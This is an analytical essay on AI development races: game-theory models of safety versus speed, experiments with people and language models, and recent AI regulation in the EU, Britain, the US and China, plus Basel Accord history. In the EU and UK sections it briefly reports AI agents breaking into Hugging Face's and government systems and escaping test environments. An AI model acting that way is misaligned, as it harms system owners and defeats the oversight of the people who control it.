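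Sanctions can go wrong in the same way. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but who also slow themselves down by doing so. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the rival, careful development prevails wherever it is better for the group. But sanctions can also reduce innovation where the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Rewards, such as sharing staff and knowledge with careful developers, avoid this problem in several of the scenarios because they speed up those developers instead of slowing down their rivals.

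Copying a rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't deter developers from taking risks in a short race, because an UNSAFE developer takes the prize before retaliation can hurt it. In a long race, where income earned during the race matters more than the prize, careful strategies do much better.

There is some reason to doubt the size of the low-risk region, because these models leave out harm to people outside the race. Setbacks affect only the developer or, in one extension, the others in the race too. Faster progress may justify a 20% chance that a company loses its investment, but the same chance of an attack on a power grid is harder to justify. Counting that risk would shrink the region in which rules do harm.

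### Slowing down when a rival can see

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses one safety level and never learns whether its rivals have held back. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms watch each other and decide when to stop developing permanently. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but the models already built are harmless. If the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If it is high, the firm stops if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt.

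A firm would rather stop development, provided its rival does too, once the chance of disaster in the next month reaches the percentage by which that month's work would raise its profits. If profits would rise by 3%, the firm carries on when the risk is 2% but would rather stop when it reaches 3%. Fudenberg and Koh proved that neither firm goes past this point if each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue alone.

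If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, it can be rational for both never to stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is reckless and will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can make things worse for a while, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

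This result is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. A follower that knows how capable its rival is can work out how little safety it needs to sacrifice to win, whereas a firm can stop if it knows that its rival has stopped. A bargain therefore needs above all to reveal what each side is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, turned in September from stopping to pacing. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If λ is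 the risk of disaster per unit of time, averaged in a suitable way over the course of a race, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and a permanent race can't.

The term 1 − g is how much faster racing is than keeping pace with safety knowledge. The lower limit uses α − β, the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together, so below that limit the firms would rather both race than both keep pace with safety knowledge. The upper limit uses α, the gain from a firm's own progress. Above that limit, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival races.

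In one of the paper's examples, the risk is 0.9, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if everyone expects a race, slowing down lowers the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, and that 1.5% loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster progress in safety makes agreement easier. If g were 0.9, the limits would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would be possible at much lower levels of risk.

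Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see only what their rival has released, after a fixed delay. When the risk is between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger secret lead before its rival can respond. A duty to report internal capabilities would shorten the delay. Reporting is among the cheapest safety duties, so such a rule could be unusually cost-effective if the real risk is in this middle range.

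### How strong is the pull of competition?

Adding competitors usually increases the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

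This may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep building. A rule that binds every firm frees each one from the pressure to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI but can reduce the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size. This is because a firm with more to spend can spend some of it on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

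In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much of the racing comes from competition itself. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on improving their AI models. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

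A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total risk by enough. Gan calls the required cut the lab's hurdle, and for N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting for a payoff, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one pace for all three, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%. No lab would lose its place by delaying, and the labs would count the whole risk instead of a third each.

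The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8-point difference, and the externality (the part of the risk that each lab imposes on the others) accounts for the other 0.5.

| Situation | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

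Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe in an all-out race instead of 75%, that average dropped to 44%.

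These numbers illustrate the argument but don't measure the real race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces leave unexplained. Labs might also race because they think the risk is low. If the risk in an all-out race is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%, although those surveys didn't ask about an all-out race. The ideal common rule is also extreme, leaving just 0.06% of computing power for research.

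If one lab alone slows to the common pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize, and rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

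On its own, devoting more computing power to safety has a similar weakness. When Gan raised the share that every lab devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs responded by doing more capability research, and the risk fell only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, will not slow the race. Labs would slow down if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

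### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the players agree on how large the risk is. Real developers and governments disagree widely about it, and may be playing different games as a result. In the table of SAFE and UNSAFE payoffs, a developer who believes the risk is 20% sees no dilemma, while one who believes it is 90% would be willing to choose SAFE if others did. Better evidence about the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as any penalty would.

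Most of the models also include only the losses a disaster would cause to those in the race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Liability law and regulation can make firms take that harm into account, at least for disasters small enough to leave survivors who can sue.

The players in these models are nearly always companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but military secrecy makes it harder for governments than for companies to see what a rival is doing, and a new government may abandon its predecessor's promises. In a bargain between jurisdictions, governments also agree on rules before companies decide how to respond to them, and none of these models includes both steps.

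Finally, in the models, precautions only slow developers down. But some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, so companies have a reason to do it however intense the competition is.

### People and language models in the same race

There is very little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of the 340 who finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and paid more for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end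 won 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at the 90% risk level than at 60%, but they were not. At 90%, someone who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival could expect about 12 units from a typical race of nine rounds, while two people who both stayed Safe could expect 59 each. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Their general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group did take more risks, but the researchers added it later, and 69% of its members were South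 African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups, so the risk level may not explain the whole difference.

The clearest pattern was imitation. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among people who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80–90% higher if their opponent had just played Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were if anything more likely to do it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the results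 don't establish cause and effect. The experiment gives reasonable support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but little to the idea that trailing causes it.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game with 41 short questions. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for the two choices, could alter what it did later. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Anyone who uses language models to predict how companies would respond to a safety rule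 would need to run similar checks first.

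## Are governments weakening AI rules in order to compete?

Governments have moved in different directions on AI rules since 2023. The EU has delayed one part of its AI law and begun enforcing another, and Britain has not passed the frontier law its government promised. The United States dropped its main federal order and later turned to voluntary commitments, while China has kept binding rules and plans more. This record fits neither of two predictions well. If governments behaved like the developers in the racing models, they would keep weakening their rules to compete. Under the Brussels effect, standards would rise because companies follow EU rules everywhere and other governments copy them.

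A weaker rule is evidence of a race to the bottom only if foreign competition caused the change. Governments could also weaken rules because of US trade pressure, domestic lobbying or new evidence about AI, and each cause should weaken them in a different way. For example, US trade pressure should mostly produce relief for American companies, while domestic lobbying should produce relief for the local industries that asked for it.

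### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that were to apply in stages over three years. According to Chatham House, the London foreign affairs think tank, France and Germany had by then successfully lobbied, citing competitiveness, for weaker duties on the large models that other AI products are built on.

Companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral then signed an open letter requesting a two-year delay, according to *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission's planned simplification package would not completely overhaul the Act. Two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament approved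 the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. That part took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as university admissions software | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
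| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff "AI literacy" | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
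| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Duty applies from 2 August 2026 | Duty applies from 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | No change to this date |

Some less visible changes matter as much as the dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without complying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product no longer counts as high-risk on that ground.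 Estimates of the Act's cost depend heavily on how many systems are high-risk, so the narrower definition could save industry more than the delay does.

The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized businesses use the simplified quality management system that the Act had offered only to the smallest firms. That is a sensible response to the high set-up cost that CEPS estimated. But the real savings are probably smaller than the Commission forecast, because more than half of the forecast savings were to come from lifting the literacy duty, which legislators only weakened.

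### Why the EU changed course

The regulation gives mainly administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies need were late, and the national authorities that should supervise those companies were set up late. The Council, which represents the member states, put more weight on competition when it announced the law's adoption in June. In its statement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The Council also traces the whole simplification programme to the reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on Europe's economy.

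Late standards are a good reason for a delay, because a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but machinery left the Act permanently because of domestic lobbying. In April 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told an industrial fair in Hanover that he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The heads of SAP and Siemens signed a similar appeal, which heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports alongside an objection from the TÜV association, whose members test products for a living and so also had a commercial interest. Four days after Merz's speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. About two weeks later they accepted the machinery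 exemption, for which Germany had "pushed hard", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Whether the exemption lowers safety depends on the requirements that the Commission now writes into machinery law, which are supposed to give the same level of protection.

The evidence for American pressure is weaker. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Financial Times interview in which an unnamed senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU listens to concerns but that a third country does not decide its laws, according to *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The Omnibus supports the spokesman to some extent. Most of the companies selling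 frontier models in Europe are American, so Washington had the most to gain from cuts to the rules on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not change when enforcement of those rules begins. Washington may still have asked for changes it did not get.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame large technology companies for the EU's roll-back of digital rights. For *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), they compared the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft and trade associations, and found many close matches, particularly on data protection. The matches show that these companies got much of what they wanted, but not that their lobbying was the cause, because others wanted the same things. The groups themselves conclude that insurers were probably decisive in one change, the loosening of limits on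 automated decisions.

New evidence did influence the Omnibus, but it made the rules stricter. The ban on AI "nudification" followed a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

The EU has gained stronger powers to enforce its frontier rules, while its high-risk rules are delayed. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Days before these powers took effect, an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests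 for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

Europe has stayed strict on frontier developers while postponing its high-risk rules, which fall on banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe. A race to the bottom among frontier regulators would look different. But Europe gives up little by being strict with frontier developers, because it has few of its own and foreign companies pay most of the compliance costs.

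The EU could still enforce its rules leniently. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A government that understaffs its regulator lowers its standard without changing the law, and outsiders may not notice for years.

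Other governments have mostly declined to copy the Act. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many potential imitators have given up on binding rules or have put their relations with the United States or China first. Chatham House adds that critics accuse the EU of over-regulating a technology in which it has little stake, since it has few frontier companies and makes few advanced chips. But Europe also had no dominant social network when its data protection law spread around the world. The bigger difference is probably that governments now badly want AI investment and fear losing access to American models.

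EU rules could still spread to other countries through companies. Most major developers have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Chatham House. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, whereas a rule about recruitment software covers only the version that European employers use. The rules for frontier models are therefore more likely to spread than the rules the EU has delayed. But it is hard to tell how much the code has changed what companies do, because many of them had published safety frameworks before they signed it.

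### Britain's missing frontier bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. That July, in its first King's Speech, which set out the laws it planned to pass, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". People expected a draft bill by the end of the year. About 20 months after the speech there was still no bill or consultation, a delay criticised in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The 2026 speech did not mention an AI bill.

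The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended this position on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he was rejecting calls for compulsory independent tests, and that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

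Reynolds's worry, unlike the one in the racing models, is that British customers will lose access to foreign products. Customers in Country A had the same problem when it tested every model sold there. Meta's and Apple's delayed launches in Europe show that this can happen. But OpenAI threatened to leave the EU and then stayed, so late access seems more likely than none, even though Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power. Chatham House explains the missing bill differently, saying the government has concentrated on winning American investment and aligning its business environment with that of the United States. Both explanations rest on Britain's dependence on America, and neither requires a direct threat from Washington.

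The government is also less united than Reynolds's answer implies. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, ministers could order some of the tests that Reynolds doesn't want to make compulsory.

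In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that, among other gaps, Britain has no statutory powers to gain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. The committee also argued that protection helps competitiveness, because AI will not spread through the British economy if people don't trust it. By then, AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Reynolds still rejected a testing law three weeks after the report, so new evidence has not yet outweighed the fear of losing access.

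### America's turn away from rules, and partly back

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* calls President Biden's executive order of October 2023 the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI. President Trump revoked the order shortly after taking office in 2025. That December he ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws, and the foundation, which opposes deregulation, notes that he set no deadline for a national framework to replace them. Developers' actual duties changed less than the government's tone, since Biden's order had imposed minimal binding constraints on them, in Chatham House's judgment.

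Rivalry with China was the main public justification. Abiri describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. American AI companies were lobbying in the same direction as the administration, so it is very difficult to tell how much of the policy was due to rivalry with China and how much to the companies' lobbying. The United States also put pressure on other countries during this period. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

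Federal policy moved partway back toward oversight in 2026, through a June order on showing officials new models before release and the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both are voluntary. New evidence explains this change better than competition does, because the order followed reports about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. Competition can't explain it, since China was no less of a rival in June 2026 than six months earlier, but it may still explain why the administration chose commitments over law. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

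### China's binding rules and flexible enforcement

China has not repealed its AI rules in response to American deregulation, but its security assessments have become much faster since Baidu's long wait. Abiri attributes this to standard paperwork, but regulators who want a domestic industry to succeed could also speed up assessments by asking fewer questions. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that Beijing has already used enforcement for industrial purposes, when its crackdown on internet platforms pushed large technology companies towards core technologies such as AI. A government with strict rules and wide discretion can enforce them loosely when it is worried about growth and tightly after a scandal, without publishing a new law.

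On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Officials who share that worry have a reason to legislate regardless of what America does. The plan is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but fairly weak evidence until there is a legal text and some sign of how strictly officials will apply it.

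### Why organised companies often win

Safety rules put visible costs on a few companies and spread their benefits thinly over everyone else. Suppose that each year an EU rule costs each of five developers €20 million and prevents €450 million of expected harm, shared equally among 450 million people. The rule saves €350 million more than it costs. But each developer would pay up to €20 million a year to get rid of it, while each resident gains one euro and has almost no reason to write to a politician. Anyone abroad whom the rule also protects has no vote on it.

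The digital industry's annual EU lobbying budget rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Those totals cover lobbying on every digital law, from privacy to competition policy, and a bigger budget doesn't prove greater influence. The public can also win when the harm is easy to picture. The nudification ban passed within months of the Grok scandal, as part of a law meant mainly to reduce the burden on business.

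Large companies may even want a rule if it hurts smaller rivals more. The same compliance work takes a far larger share of a small developer's revenue, and a big company might accept its own costs to keep the small one weak. Yet Nolan reports that Meta and Alphabet attacked the AI Act partly by arguing that its broad definition of high-risk AI would make it harder for smaller developers to compete. If they expected to gain from that, they had no reason to complain. Their own compliance costs probably mattered more to them, and small businesses made a more sympathetic example.

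The warning that China will win the AI race is useful to almost anyone who opposes a rule. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a global competition that policy would decide. Abiri argues that the idea survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. These motives are a reason to be suspicious of the warning, but they don't make it false. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone under stricter rules, so a company risks little by exaggerating. One check is whether the speaker also accepts measures that protect the American lead but hurt the speaker's own interests. A chipmaker that cites competition with China to oppose safety rules, but also opposes limits on chip sales to China, is probably thinking mostly about its revenue.

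### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Allies of AI companies and supporters of safety rules both ran campaign groups in the US congressional elections of November 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. The Democrats won both houses. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times cited voter surveys and attributed the win partly to concern about AI and data centres. But Transformer thought that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

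Transformer's view is easier to believe, because voters can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The campaign groups' successes are also weak evidence of their influence, since a group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful in a Democratic landslide whether or not its money changed any votes. Contests between two candidates of the same party, one backed by industry money and the other by pro-safety money, would be much better evidence.

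The result at least weakens the idea that industry money makes AI regulation politically impossible. Transformer now considers strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance, but that it would take time.

### When AI companies ask for regulation

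Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the companies it governs instead of the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, used the term "regulatory capture" in late 2026 to criticize a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for laws to slow frontier development. The worry is that Anthropic is already a leader and can afford to comply with rules that a challenger can't. Sacks's critics question his own interests. The Heinrich Böll Foundation points out that Trump's December 2025 order put Sacks, who has investments in AI, in charge of developing the national framework.

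Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere, but he wants tougher regulation than Amodei does. He objects that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing and audit practices that Anthropic already has. He is especially doubtful about letting outside evaluators work inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also argues that evaluators' pay would threaten their independence. They would depend on the people they are checking if the AI industry's backers paid them as well as Anthropic pays its own staff, and they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they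 earned a fifth as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Sacks and Karpf use similar arguments to reach opposite conclusions. The best reply to Sacks is that the frontier laws states have passed are a poor way to crush start-ups, since California's revenue threshold lets a new company grow very large before it has to comply in full. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also want similar rules, including the Commons committee and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supported the November letter to EU leaders. The best reply to Karpf is that Amodei's later plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes well beyond self-regulation, because it includes mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Karpf's point about who pays the evaluators is much harder to answer, and it would apply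 under a law too.

Some of the evidence about motives is weak. Karpf observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. But in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would, so a sincere executive could reasonably keep going while asking for a rule that binds everyone. Support from rivals is also ambiguous evidence. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the September proposals, which makes it less likely that the proposals would give Anthropic a special advantage, but the proposals could still favor all the leading companies over newcomers.

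A company's private lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays. If it praises a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for exemptions, or supports testing until a legislature proposes a test that its own model might fail, regulatory capture is the better explanation for its public support. Consistency over time would count in its favour, especially if it asked for the same slowdown when it was behind, since freezing everyone's position usually benefits only the leader. Legislators could also test a company's motives directly by proposing that the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. A developer hoping for a friendly auditor would have much more to lose from this than one that wants real scrutiny.

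## How have other industries struck such bargains?

Governments worried that strict rules would handicap their own firms long before they thought of regulating AI. In 1987 a group of countries agreed to cut back on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1988 the main banking countries agreed to make their banks safer together. The EU and the United States made a more modest agreement in 1998 to accept some of each other's tests and inspections. Aviation authorities came to trust each other so fully that one authority's mistake spread around the world.

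### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose before anyone else does. More capital makes a bank safer but its services more expensive. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders of both demand a 50% return, the first has to earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. A regulator who demands more capital therefore protects the country's financial system, but the country's banks lose business abroad. Kapstein found that states had often put their banks' business ahead of safety, which he calls "competitive deregulation".

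US regulators had to choose between safety and competitiveness after 1982, when several Latin American countries could not service their debts. The nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund, which would help the debtors pay, but in return wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose customers to foreign rivals, particularly Japanese banks, which held much less capital. Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

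Paul Volcker, who chaired the US central bank, made the first attempt at an international minimum for bank capital in 1984, but his foreign counterparts rejected the 5% he suggested (Amrein, 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). A committee of supervisors from twelve countries, which met in Basel, kept comparing national definitions of capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed the committee and announced a joint standard. US regulators delayed applying it until more countries had joined (Lichtenstein, 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). Japanese banks still saw the standard as a threat, because they could not do international business without access to New York and London. Japan agreed terms with the United States and Britain in September, and the whole committee had a common framework by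 December.

The final rule, in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), requires a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. At least half must be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. Suppose a bank has $100 million each in US government bonds, home mortgages and company loans. The weights are 0%, 50% and 100%, so its weighted assets are $150 million and it needs $12 million of capital. The 8% figure had little theory behind it. The committee's chairman later said it was set "by the seat of the pants", and Amrein notes that most banks already had between 7% and 10%.

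In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) reports that by the end of 1993 the international banks of the leading member countries held more capital than the accord's minimum, often by a wide margin. More than 100 countries had adopted the accord by the late 1990s, although Quillin points out that it had no enforcement mechanism. Simmons argues that this happened because banks lend to each other and avoid partners that look weak. Once the dominant financial centres had a clear standard, a country that ignored it gave its own banks a bad reputation.

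Scholars disagree about who gained. Kapstein attributes the accord to market pressures, a shared understanding of the risks and leadership by powerful states. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that Japan agreed only because American market power had ruled out the status quo. They are probably right about the motive, given how Congress came to support an agreement. But Japan's finance ministry was also worried about how little capital Japanese banks had, and it used the talks to make them raise more. Japanese taxpayers, who would have to rescue a failed bank, could have gained from the accord even if the banks lost business.

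Japan also won a concession that later hurt it. Its banks owned shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and the accord let them count 45% of these unrealised gains as capital. A bank whose shareholdings had doubled in value from ¥100 billion to ¥200 billion could count ¥45 billion. If prices then halved, it would lose all of that capital. Japanese share prices did roughly halve after 1989. The compromise that brought Japan into the accord had made the rule least protective in a crash, when banks most needed the capital.

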